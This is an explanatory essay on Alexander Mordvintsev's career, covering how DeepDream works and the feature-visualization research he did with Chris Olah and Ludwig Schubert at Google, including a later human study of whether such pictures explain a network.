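# Alexander Mordvintsev: from computer vision engineer to creator of DeepDream and neural cellular automata

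## Education, early computer vision work and the move to Google Zurich

Alexander Mordvintsev (born 1985) is a researcher and artist at Google in Zurich. In 2015 he wrote DeepDream, a program that alters a picture step by step to exaggerate the patterns an image-recognition network already detects in it. In 2020 he led the work that introduced neural cellular automata, grids of simple cells that learn to grow into a chosen pattern. On his website he calls himself "a tinkerer, coder, researcher, and artist" and says he visualises things to understand how they work. He came to modern neural networks fairly late, at 28 or 29, after several years of work on ship simulators and conventional computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images.

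### Programming from scratch

Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* places Mordvintsev's childhood in Miass, a Russian city on the eastern side of the Urals, while *DeepDream*, by the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, places it in St Petersburg. He got his first computer when he was about six, according to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*. It used an old black-and-white television as a monitor and came with books of tiny programs to type in, many of which drew geometric patterns. In Le Random's *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025), he recalled that the machines of his childhood in the 1990s were roughly those of the West in the 1980s: ZX Spectrums, other computers with the same Z80 processor, and clones of early Intel chips. Owners had to program many things from scratch,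 which he thinks made it easier to get hooked on tinkering than it is now, when so much else competes for attention.

He taught himself to code on a Soviet-era clone of the IBM PC by simulating the motion of planets, the diffusion of gas and the behaviour of ant colonies. In such programs, the programmer specifies how each planet, molecule or ant behaves, and the behaviour of the whole appears only when the program runs. He told Kate Vass in *CHAPTER III — ORGANISM* that his childhood books also covered cellular automata, which are grids of cells repeatedly updated by one rule, based only on each cell and its neighbours. He told Quanta Magazine that the appeal was a tiny universe "where you have full control". He went back to such simulations years later, and told Vass this was a return to his roots.

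In the early 2000s he entered programming contests for Russian schoolchildren. He also became interested in the demoscene, a subculture of programmers who write short programs that produce striking pictures and sound. Its competitions often limit programs to 64 or even 4 kilobytes, so entrants have to compute their images from compact formulas and rules. He showed his work "The Flow" at the Assembly demo party in Helsinki in 2009. In 2010 he received a master's degree in computer science from the St Petersburg university now known as ITMO.

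### Ship simulators, aerial photographs and OpenCV

His first employer was Transas, a company that made simulators for training ships' crews. According to Miller, the job also included computer modeling of biological systems, in this case coral reefs. Another department later invited him to join because it needed someone to develop computer vision algorithms. He said in an interview with ITMO University that neither he nor anyone there had done this before. He had to learn the field quickly and was surprised to find that he really liked it. He also worked on reconstructing the 3D shape of terrain and buildings from aerial photographs.

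Alongside the job, Mordvintsev contributed to OpenCV, a free library of computer vision algorithms that Gary Bradski had started at Intel in 1999. OpenCV runs as fast compiled C++ code, but "bindings" let programmers call it from Python, which takes far fewer lines to express the same idea. In 2011 he proposed a project called *OpenCV samples in Python* to Google Summer of Code, Google's programme of paid student work on open-source software. He offered to write a comprehensive set of "new nontrivial samples" and to improve the Python interface. For a second project in 2012, *Python examples for OpenCV*, he planned to write more examples, extend the bindings and fix the bugs he found.

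Both pages record only what he planned to write, but the project evidently trusted him afterwards. OpenCV's documentation credits Abid Rahman K. with starting its Python tutorials in 2013 under Mordvintsev's guidance, and lists the two as the tutorials' only contributors. OpenCV's *GSoC 2014* lists him as mentor to another student, Vitaly Lyudvichenko, for a project on edge-aware filters, which smooth an image while keeping the boundaries between objects sharp. Such filters are typical of the computer vision he had learned, in which a person decides what counts as an edge and writes the arithmetic to find it.

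### Google, SafeSearch and a late surprise

In 2014 a Google recruiter found Mordvintsev's name in an old list of school contest participants and invited him to an interview. The recruiter had apparently set out to see what the winners were doing by then. Mordvintsev told ITMO University that he had been lucky, though he did not think the interview was extremely difficult. By the time he told this story, three of his university groupmates also worked at Google's Zurich office, along with about a dozen others from his department.

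Mordvintsev joined Google as a software engineer. Miller describes the start as a disappointment because Mordvintsev was "a computer vision guy", few teams in Zurich did computer vision, and he ended up on the SafeSearch team, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. But Mordvintsev told ITMO University that he felt lucky, because his team was among the first at Google to put neural networks into a working product, and he learned there how they behaved in practice. The two accounts are compatible, since sorting explicit pictures from harmless ones is a natural use for an image classifier.

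Finding out why image-recognition networks worked was not part of Mordvintsev's job, but Miller and the Kate Vass Galerie both report that he investigated them in what Google calls 20 percent time. Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* of 2004 encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time, "in addition to their regular projects", on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and named Google News among the results. However, Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy*, from April 2015, cited a 2013 Quartz report that 20 percent time was "as good as dead" because employees found it too hard to get away from their normal work.

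Mordvintsev's knowledge of neural networks stopped at the 1980s. Researchers of that decade had hoped for a great deal, he told ITMO University, but "their hopes did not come true". He was therefore astonished at how well the networks worked at Google. The central idea had changed little. In the Le Random conversation, he pointed out that convolutional networks, the kind used for images, already appeared in publications of the 1980s, but few people paid attention because the hardware was not ready.

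Data had been scarce too. Before 2009, the usual collections of labelled pictures held tens of thousands of images at most. *ImageNet*, released that year, held over 3 million, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). When Mordvintsev had last encountered neural networks, they had seemed a failed promise, but he now worked at Google, which had plenty of both data and computing power.

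Mordvintsev cited a remark he attributed to Richard Feynman, that one cannot understand what one cannot build. He added that engineers can nevertheless build a working mechanism without fully understanding it. They knew how to train a neural network, but had no formal theory to explain why it did some tasks better than others. In his childhood simulations, by contrast, he had written every rule himself. He read the main research papers, experimented with networks that others had already trained, and by early 2015 had some visually interesting results.

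### How a convolutional network learns to classify a picture

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network turns this grid into a list of scores, one for each category it can recognise, by passing the numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small filters. A filter is a little block of numbers, or weights, that the program slides across the whole picture. At every position the program multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

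$$a = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the numbers under the filter, the $w_i$ are its weights and $b$ is the constant. The result $a$ is an activation, the number that a unit in the network outputs for a given input. It roughly measures how strongly the unit responds.

A filter with three rows and three columns, whose weights are −1, 0 and 1 in every row and whose $b$ is zero, detects vertical edges in a grey picture that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Where the brightness under the filter is 10 everywhere, the products cancel and the activation is 0. Where the brightness is 200 under the right-hand column and 10 elsewhere, the activation is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570.

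The next layer applies its own filters to the activations of the first, and so on upwards. Without a step such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the whole stack would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer of multiplying and adding. With it, later layers can respond to combinations of what earlier layers detect. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described typical networks of the time as having 10 to 30 layers. The first perhaps responds to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes or components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The program then converts the final scores into probabilities that add up to one.

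Most of the work in this history uses GoogLeNet, a network with 22 layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as one version of a design codenamed Inception, which was meant to make networks deeper and wider without increasing the amount of computation. GoogLeNet set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet contest, both in classifying images and in locating objects in them.

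ImageNet is a dataset of human-labelled photographs, sorted into categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The Kate Vass Galerie's essay mistakenly calls it a network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest, which began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. When people say a network was "trained on ImageNet", they usually mean the contest's 2012 selection of 1,000 categories, with over a million training images.

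That selection is lopsided, and a network trained on these pictures gets a lot of practice with dogs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The Kate Vass Galerie puts the number of breeds at 120 and explains them as a test of "fine-grained classification", telling very similar things apart. According to the textbook, the reasons for the exact choice of categories are not entirely clear.

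Training begins with random weights, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. The program gives the network a labelled photograph, say of a beagle, and measures the error as a single number, the loss. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. It is about 6.9 if the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.001, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

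The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, meaning all the weights and constants in the network. A gradient is a list of numbers saying how a quantity changes when each input or parameter is nudged. If the entry for one weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002, so the program lowers the weight slightly instead. It adjusts every parameter in this way:

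$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. An efficient procedure, backpropagation, obtains the whole gradient in one pass from the last layer back to the first. After millions of examples the filters have become useful detectors, and no engineer has specified what any of them should detect. That is why someone who knows every number in a trained network may still be unable to say how it tells a beagle from a cat.

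The same calculus works on the picture. Backpropagation can carry on past the first layer to the pixels, and so give the gradient of any score or activation with respect to the image. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, that is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value. The parameters now stay fixed while the program changes the image $x$, and it adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, because the aim is to make the chosen activation $a$ larger:

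$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

For the edge filter above, the gradient at the edge equals the filter's weights, which are −1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. A step of size 5 darkens the left column from 10 to 5 and brightens the right from 200 to 205. The activation rises from 570 to 600, and the edge in the picture becomes slightly sharper. For a unit higher in the network, the change to the pixels can be far more complex.

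Researchers had tried this before Mordvintsev joined Google. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits Erhan and colleagues with the idea of searching for an image that maximises a chosen neuron's activity. It applies the method to networks trained on the ImageNet contest data and produces recognisable images for whole categories. The paper also uses the pixel gradient without altering the picture. For a given photograph, the gradient of the "dog" score shows which pixels would affect that score most if they changed slightly, and a map of those pixels roughly indicates where the dog is.

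## DeepDream: the 2015 experiment, its authors and its release

Mordvintsev wrote DeepDream in May 2015. It builds on two methods that researchers at Oxford University had already published for studying a network using the pixel gradient. One produces an image of a whole category, and the other rebuilds a photograph from the activations of a single layer.

### What the Oxford group had already done

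For the category images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a blank picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* they adjusted its pixels to maximise

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for category $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the raw score, not the final probability, because a program can also raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of all other categories, which need not make the picture any more like a dog. They tried the probability too, and the results were less striking.

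Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph survives at each layer. They recorded the activations $\Phi_0$ that a photograph produced at one layer. Then, starting from random noise, they searched for a picture $x$ that produced nearly the same activations:

$$\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

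Here $R$ is a penalty on pictures that do not look like photographs. Its main part is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is 0 for a row with brightness 10, 10, 10 and 72,200 for a row with brightness 10, 200, 10.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers still looked like the original photograph, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the last few layers recovered only a loose arrangement of parts, and a picture of a flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes in different places. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the search still matched the activations closely, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural. Images made this way are therefore legible partly because of the penalty and not only because of the network, a caution that also applies to much of the later work.

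In both of its papers, the Oxford team kept the network's weights fixed and changed the image. Miller mistakenly writes that the team adjusted the connections between neurons, and that Mordvintsev's great idea was to keep them fixed and let the image change. Mordvintsev changed the goal. The Oxford team altered the image to represent a chosen category or to reconstruct a particular photograph, whereas DeepDream exaggerates whatever a layer detects.

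He reached that goal in stages. Kate Vass Galerie's *Just before DeepDream* dates one of his own category images to January 2015, part of a set of 1,000 that he made with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and an algorithm inspired by an earlier paper. The gallery says these pictures still lacked resolution and rich detail. He worked on their fidelity over the following months and only then stopped specifying a target category.

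### The night of 18 May 2015

Mordvintsev told the art blogger Jason Bailey in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019) that he had wanted for quite a while to see whether a network could add detail to a real photograph. He was trying to make a picture sharper than the original, a problem called super-resolution, rather than to make it dreamlike. The network did add details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

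Mordvintsev started with a desktop wallpaper of a beagle and a kitten, each sitting on a tree stump in a meadow. Miller reports that he used only the part with the kitten. After several passes, the kitten had two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and canine features all over its body. The background had turned into geometric patterns with a couple of spiders in them.

He posted several images on an internal Google site, expecting nobody to notice them for a while. But it was late afternoon at Google's headquarters in California, where the pictures spread quickly. By morning in Zurich, colleagues had left many comments. Miller notes that until then he had been an unknown engineer on the SafeSearch team.

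Accounts differ on how the night began. In Miller's version, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight, sure that he had heard a noise, and went to check whether he had locked the terrace door. The idea came to him in the living room, and he was still writing up the results at 2 a.m. He told Bailey that he woke from a nightmare and started the experiment at 2 a.m., and Kate Vass Galerie's account also places a nightmare at that hour. He could easily have woken from a nightmare and imagined a noise. The difference in times is minor but harder to reconcile, because Miller has him finishing the work at about the hour when the other accounts have it beginning.

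Miller and the gallery both date the experiment to 18 May 2015, and Mordvintsev evidently agrees. According to Verse, a digital art platform, he rendered an image on 18 May 2021 for the program's sixth anniversary, using the original starting picture and network. But Bailey's caption dates one of the first DeepDream images, *Custard Apple*, to 16 May 2015. Either the caption is wrong or Mordvintsev had a version of the method running two days earlier. An earlier version would fit the months of preparation better than Miller's claim that Mordvintsev saw "in an instant" what everyone else had missed.

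### How the algorithm works

Google released the code as a notebook, a document that combines explanations with runnable code. Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* reproduces the notebook in full. The code uses GoogLeNet and, by default, the layer inception_4c/output, in the fifth of the network's nine main blocks.

The program feeds in a picture, stops at the chosen layer and reads off the activations $a_i$. It then looks for a change to the pixels that would increase

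$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$$

which is half the squared norm, or squared length, of the list of activations. The square is what makes the program exaggerate. Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations of 10 and 1. Raising the first by 0.1 would add about 1 to the total, while raising the second by 0.1 would add only about 0.1. A strong response therefore pulls on the pixels ten times as hard as a response a tenth its size, and a unit with an activation of zero does not pull at all. Mordvintsev and colleagues put the instruction into words as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

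In code this takes one line. The derivative of $\frac{1}{2}a^2$ is $a$, so the program copies the activations into the place where the gradient belongs and lets backpropagation carry them down to the pixels. With $g$ for the resulting pixel gradient, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + 1.5\,\frac{g}{\text{mean}\,|g|}$$

Dividing by the average size of the gradient makes every step change the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by 1.5 on average. Without the division, the steps would be tiny in some pictures and enormous in others.

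Before each step, the program also shifts the whole picture by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, then shifts it back afterwards. This favors patterns that excite the layer in many slightly different positions and discourages fine speckle that would excite it in only one. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) adopted this technique from Mordvintsev and his colleagues in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. In their tests with AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, the random shifts produced larger and crisper structures.

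The remaining part of the method deals with size. The program makes three smaller copies of the picture, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, and starts with the smallest. After ten steps it subtracts the unaltered small copy from the altered one, which leaves only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the original and takes ten more steps. The notebook calls the scales "octaves". For its example, a photograph of clouds 1024 pixels wide and 575 high, the default settings give 40 steps:

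| Scale | Approximate size in pixels | Steps | Final width of a pattern drawn 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 10 | 275 |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 10 | 196 |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 10 | 140 |
| 4 | 1024 × 575 | 10 | 100 |

A unit in the network responds to patterns of a roughly fixed size in pixels. On the smallest copy, a dog's head 100 pixels wide spans more than a quarter of the picture's width, and it grows to 275 pixels as the picture is enlarged. On the full-sized copy, the same unit can add smaller heads, some of them inside the large one. This gives finished images a fractal look, with eyes inside faces inside larger faces. Enlarging a picture and then filling in detail also fits the super-resolution experiment Mordvintsev had set out to do.

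The steps reinforce one another. If part of a cloud slightly excites a bird detector, the first step makes that part look a little more like a bird. This raises the detector's activation, which gives it more influence on the next step. Mahendran and Vedaldi later defined their own version, called caricaturization, which weights each unit by its response to the original photograph and keeps those weights fixed. DeepDream recalculates the weights at every step, so a pattern that appears partway through can also grow.

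Users could also enlarge the result by about 5 percent and feed it back in, and the notebook's example repeats this a hundred times. After a while the original photograph no longer matters, and random noise works equally well as a starting point. Certain patterns kept returning, and the notebook compares them to basins of attraction, which are states that a system settles into from many different starting points.

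The choice of layer changes the picture most. Lower layers add strokes and textures, an effect described in the notebook as impressionist, while higher layers add complex shapes and whole objects. The notebook also lets users guide the result with a second picture, such as one of flowers. For each position in the image, the program finds the best-matching activations in the flower picture and pushes the image towards them.

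### Dogs, eyes and dumbbells

DeepDream can only amplify what a network has learned to detect, and GoogLeNet was trained on ImageNet, which includes about 118 dog breeds. To tell a husky from a malamute, a network needs many detectors for muzzles, ears and fur. Some of these detectors respond weakly to a kitten, a cloud or a plate of food, and DeepDream strengthens those responses. Mordvintsev gave Bailey much the same explanation.

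The images also depended on the network's training data. Mordvintsev and his colleagues ran the same program on another version of GoogLeNet, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had trained on photographs of places, and those images filled up with buildings and landscapes. The starting picture influenced the result too. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

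Eyes were so common in the images that a writer for the digital art organisation Rhizome wondered why in 2015. They probably appeared so often because nearly all of ImageNet's many animal categories include eyes, which makes eye detectors useful for recognising many of them. An eye is also a simple shape, a dark disc in a lighter surround, and almost any photograph contains something that faintly resembles one.

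Mordvintsev and his colleagues also used the older kind of category image to show how training data affects what a network learns. They started from noise, adjusted the picture towards a single category such as "banana", and required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", one of their networks produced dumbbells with muscular arms. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

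An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this fault. If most of the test photographs also show someone lifting the dumbbell, a network that relies partly on the arm will still score well, and it may fail only when the dumbbell lies on the floor. The post's evidence is slight, consisting of four pictures from one network. The explanation remained a guess, because the post gives no count of the training photographs that contained arms. But the post showed that engineers could use such pictures to form a specific suspicion and then check it against the data.

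### The blog post and the code

*Inceptionism* appeared on Google's research blog in mid-June 2015. The name refers to Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet. Mordvintsev wrote the post with Mike Tyka, another software engineer, and Christopher Olah, then an intern.

The post does not specify what each of the three contributed, but Verse's *DeepDream by Alexander Mordvintsev* calls Mordvintsev the algorithm's lead author. The captions in Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* credit Tyka with pictures generated from pure noise. Tyka later made some of the first large artworks with the repeated, zooming form of DeepDream, according to Daily's *Mike Tyka*, and co-founded Google's Artists and Machine Intelligence programme. Olah's contribution to the 2015 work is less clear, though he became Mordvintsev's main partner in the research that followed.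 Two other Google engineers, Günther Noack and Matthew McNaughton, processed some of the post's examples, including a painting by Georges Seurat.

The public response was large and somewhat uneasy. KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* counted 2,324 comments under the post, including "Should I be scared?" Kate Vass Galerie reports that more than 100 articles appeared within a few days.

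Programmers and artists also wanted to know how to make such pictures. On 1 July the three engineers released the notebook with a second post, *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks*. The notebook used Caffe, a free software library for neural networks, and let users choose the layer, the number of repetitions and the amount of zoom, or plug in another network. The engineers asked people to tag their results #deepdream. Apps that needed no programming soon followed.

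### Artists, and an argument about wear

Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with neural networks, told Bailey that he remembered a picture of a strange creature that someone had leaked on Reddit before the public knew how it was made. When the code came out, he had to install Caffe, which he found very painful, and give up his prejudices against Python. He then looked for ways out of what he called "PuppySlug territory", after the legless, dog-faced creatures that the default settings tend to produce. He trained a network on album covers, with skulls as one category, and it turned faces into skulls. He also switched off selected activations, a technique he called "neural lobotomy", and got unusual textures.

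Gene Kogan made animations by zooming into the output while switching between layers. In *Deepdream prototypes*, he describes finding chalice-like bowls in one of the less used layers. Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, also names Memo Akten, Kyle McDonald, Samim Winiger and Amanda Peterson among the artists who started experimenting at once. In February 2016 the Gray Area Foundation in San Francisco showed 29 works made with neural networks and auctioned them to raise money for itself.

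Bailey admired the first images enough to want them in a museum, but thought releasing the code had been a mistake. Once everyone can use an algorithm, he argued, its effect soon reaches saturation and turns into kitsch. Mordvintsev disagreed. He had recently returned to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" by being more selective about what to amplify. He also valued how the release had helped other people, some of whom had written to say they had chosen a PhD because of DeepDream.

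They were partly talking about different things. Bailey had used the ready-made apps and conceded that his boredom reflected his own technical limits more than the network's. Thousands of people running the same few settings on the same dog-heavy network were bound to get similar pictures, and people did tire of that look quickly. Klingemann made his skulls and Kogan his bowls using the same method with a different network or layer, and neither could have done so without the code.

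Bauman (2025), in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, called DeepDream critical to the popularisation of deep learning and creativity, but Mordvintsev replied that this overstated its impact and that his contribution was "quite small". He said that computer vision researchers had been tinkering with such networks for a couple of years and that he had put what they already knew into a form the public could use. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures by computer in the 1990s, objected that a small step can matter a great deal because later steps build on it, as they do with mutations in evolution.

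Mordvintsev is largely right about the mathematics. Optimising pixels with the weights fixed was an established technique, and Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the first version of caricaturization to the earlier Oxford work on categories. But they also credit the *Inceptionism* team with the random shifts and with "two remarkable results": showing which visual structures each level of a network captures, and that such networks can generate pleasing images. These contributions go beyond packaging, and Sims's point about later steps holds for the artists as well as for the research.

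Mordvintsev made two series of DeepDream artworks in 2015 but did not yet think of himself as an artist. That changed after 2017, when his wife Iana encouraged him to make more, and by the time he spoke to Bailey he regarded the two of them as an artistic duo. He also moved from product engineering into research. He signed both 2015 posts as a software engineer, and Kate Vass Galerie describes his later role as research scientist at Google. He told Bailey he should probably have joined more in the public discussion of DeepDream, but had been more interested in finding out how the networks worked. He added that after three years of that research he still could not say he understood it.

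## Feature visualization with Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert

DeepDream exaggerates whatever a whole layer detects in a photograph, so the picture mixes the responses of hundreds of filters and cannot show what any one of them responds to. After 2015, Mordvintsev and Olah turned to that narrower question. According to Miller, Mordvintsev saw the hidden layers, those between the input and the final scores, as "transparent but very, very obscure" rather than as black boxes. Feature visualization tries to make them less obscure by producing a picture of what each part of the network responds to.

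In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the method in *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles. Schubert made several of the diagrams and an appendix with pictures for every channel in GoogLeNet. A channel is the set of activations that one filter produces across all positions in an input image.

### Choosing what to maximise

The program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen quantity. In the table, $a_{x,y,z}$ is the activation of filter $z$ at position $(x,y)$, and $S_c$ is the network's score for category $c$.

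| Target | Quantity to increase | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_{x,y,z}$ | A pattern that excites one filter at one position |
| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}$ | A pattern that excites one filter, repeated across the picture |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,z} a_{x,y,z}^2$ | A mixture of whatever the layer already detects |
| Category | $S_c$ | Something the network scores highly as, say, a beagle |

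Most pictures in the article use the channel objective. Google Research's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how GoogLeNet's layers progress from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

Searching the dataset for the photographs that activate a channel most is simpler than optimising a picture, but if all of those photographs show dogs on grass, the channel could be responding to either the dog or the grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation can separate the two because it adds only what raises the activation. This was their main reason for making pictures instead of finding them, and other researchers later tested the claim.

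### Getting rid of the noise

Plain optimisation works badly because it fills the picture with fine speckle that strongly activates the channel but does not occur in real photographs. The speckle seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

Part of the cause appears to be the way networks shrink a picture. Many filters move two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. If all the weights are equal and each filter position affects the result equally, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice the gradient of their neighbours. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard unrelated to what the channel detects.

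Researchers had tried several remedies. Some penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the picture at each step, which also weakened real edges. Others randomly shifted, rotated or resized the picture before each step so that only robust patterns would survive. DeepDream also used random shifts. A third approach limited the search to pictures that a second network, trained on real images, could generate. This gave the most realistic results, but made it hard to tell what each network had contributed.

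The 2017 article combined random transformations with a change of coordinates. The program stores the picture as a sum of waves, called a Fourier representation, instead of as pixels. The longest waves are gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture, and the shortest are sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Long waves are much stronger than short ones in photographs, so the program scales the coordinates to let long waves change quickly and short waves only slowly.

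Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient is 1 for the left pixel and −0.8 for the right. An ordinary step brightens one and darkens the other, which adds speckle. Now describe the same pixels by a shared brightness $u$ and a difference $v$:

$$p_{\text{left}} = 10u + v, \qquad p_{\text{right}} = 10u - v$$

The gradient is 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 for $u$ and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for $v$. With a step size of 0.1, $u$ rises by 0.2 and $v$ by 0.18, so the left pixel brightens by 2.18 and the right by 1.82. The activation still increases, but the two pixels now brighten together. The program treats colours similarly, because red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together.

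The pictures looked much better and developed faster, but the article doesn't establish exactly why. The new coordinates do not change which pictures score highest. They may simply speed up the search or steer it towards different results.

According to the article's author notes, Mordvintsev made the discovery behind this technique. He had found in earlier work that evening out the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the pictures. Olah then recast this as adaptive gradient descent in different coordinates, with step sizes that adjust during the search. Mordvintsev also wrote the code underlying all the experiments, which the three developed into Lucid, a free library for visualising networks. Olah drafted most of the text.

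### One unit, several meanings

A clean picture can still mislead, because a channel may respond to several things and the program usually finds only one. Mordvintsev introduced a remedy, which Olah refined: make several pictures at once and reward them for being different. For each picture, the program computes a table $G$ with an entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\, a_{x,y,j}$$

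An entry in the table is large if the two channels respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. The program compares the tables for each pair of pictures and lowers the total score when the tables are similar.

For one channel in a middle layer, the ordinary picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. The varied set included pictures without eyes and one with edges curving the other way, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Another channel responded to many kinds of ball.

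A third neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The article concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right way to divide up a network. The method also has a drawback, since pushing the images to differ from one another can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

### Two further articles in 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used these pictures as labels. For a photograph of a Labrador, its interface shows which channels respond at each position and represents each channel by its picture. Google Research's announcement of the paper contrasts "the floppy ear detector fired" with "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which means little even to experts. The interface also estimates how much each channel contributed to the answer "Labrador", multiplying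 the channel's activation by the rate at which the Labrador score rises with that activation. The project grew out of demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015, and its author notes trace many of the ideas to him. Olah later moved to OpenAI and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he has continued to study the internal structure of neural networks.

Mordvintsev was the first author of the next article, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018), which extended the idea of changing coordinates. A program that can optimise waves instead of pixels can also optimise the settings of any process that produces a picture, as long as backpropagation can pass through that process.

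One of their examples is a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour:

$$(x, y) \;\rightarrow\; (r, g, b)$$

Applying it to a grid of points produces a picture at any resolution. The program feeds this picture to an image classifier and reads off the activation $a$ of a chosen channel. It then backpropagates through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the CPPN to the CPPN's own weights:

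$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = \sum_p \frac{\partial a}{\partial c_p}\,\frac{\partial c_p}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight of the CPPN and $c_p$ runs over the colour values in the picture. The program adjusts only the CPPN's weights, so the classifier stays fixed and the pixels change only through the CPPN.

The simplest version would set the brightness at horizontal position $x$ to $wx$. With $w = 100$, the brightness at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 is 0, 50 and 100. Raising $w$ to 110 changes these values to 0, 55 and 110. Changing $w$ cannot brighten one pixel and leave its neighbours unchanged, so this version cannot produce speckle. A real CPPN has many more weights and can draw complex shapes, but its weights still affect large areas. The results resemble paintings made with coloured light, and deeper CPPNs produce finer detail. Gradually changing one CPPN's weights into another's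 makes the first picture morph into the second.

Mordvintsev told Bauman that Karl Sims had pioneered such functions from coordinates to colours, and that Kenneth Stanley and others had developed them. He also linked them to neural radiance fields, a later technique in which a network maps a point in three-dimensional space to the properties of the material there.

The article's notes credit Mordvintsev with developing the CPPN example and three others. In one, parts of the picture can be transparent, and the program places a new random background behind it at every step. The program also rewards transparency, so only the parts that matter to the chosen unit stay solid. In the other two, he optimised textures for 3D models and made style transfer (redrawing one picture in the style of another) work with a network that had previously given poor results.

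### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the 2017 method with human participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activated the channel. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs from ImageNet in others.

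The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer with the synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 percent against 91 percent, and experts did no better than laypeople. Channels hand-picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret gave no significant advantage over random ones.

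The synthetic images clearly contained useful information, but ordinary photographs contained more. The comparison may favor photographs because the test also used them. Borowski and colleagues defended this choice by saying that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images, which is reasonable for most practical purposes. The test photographs came from the two extremes of a channel's response, so the scores probably overstate how well people would do with more typical pictures.

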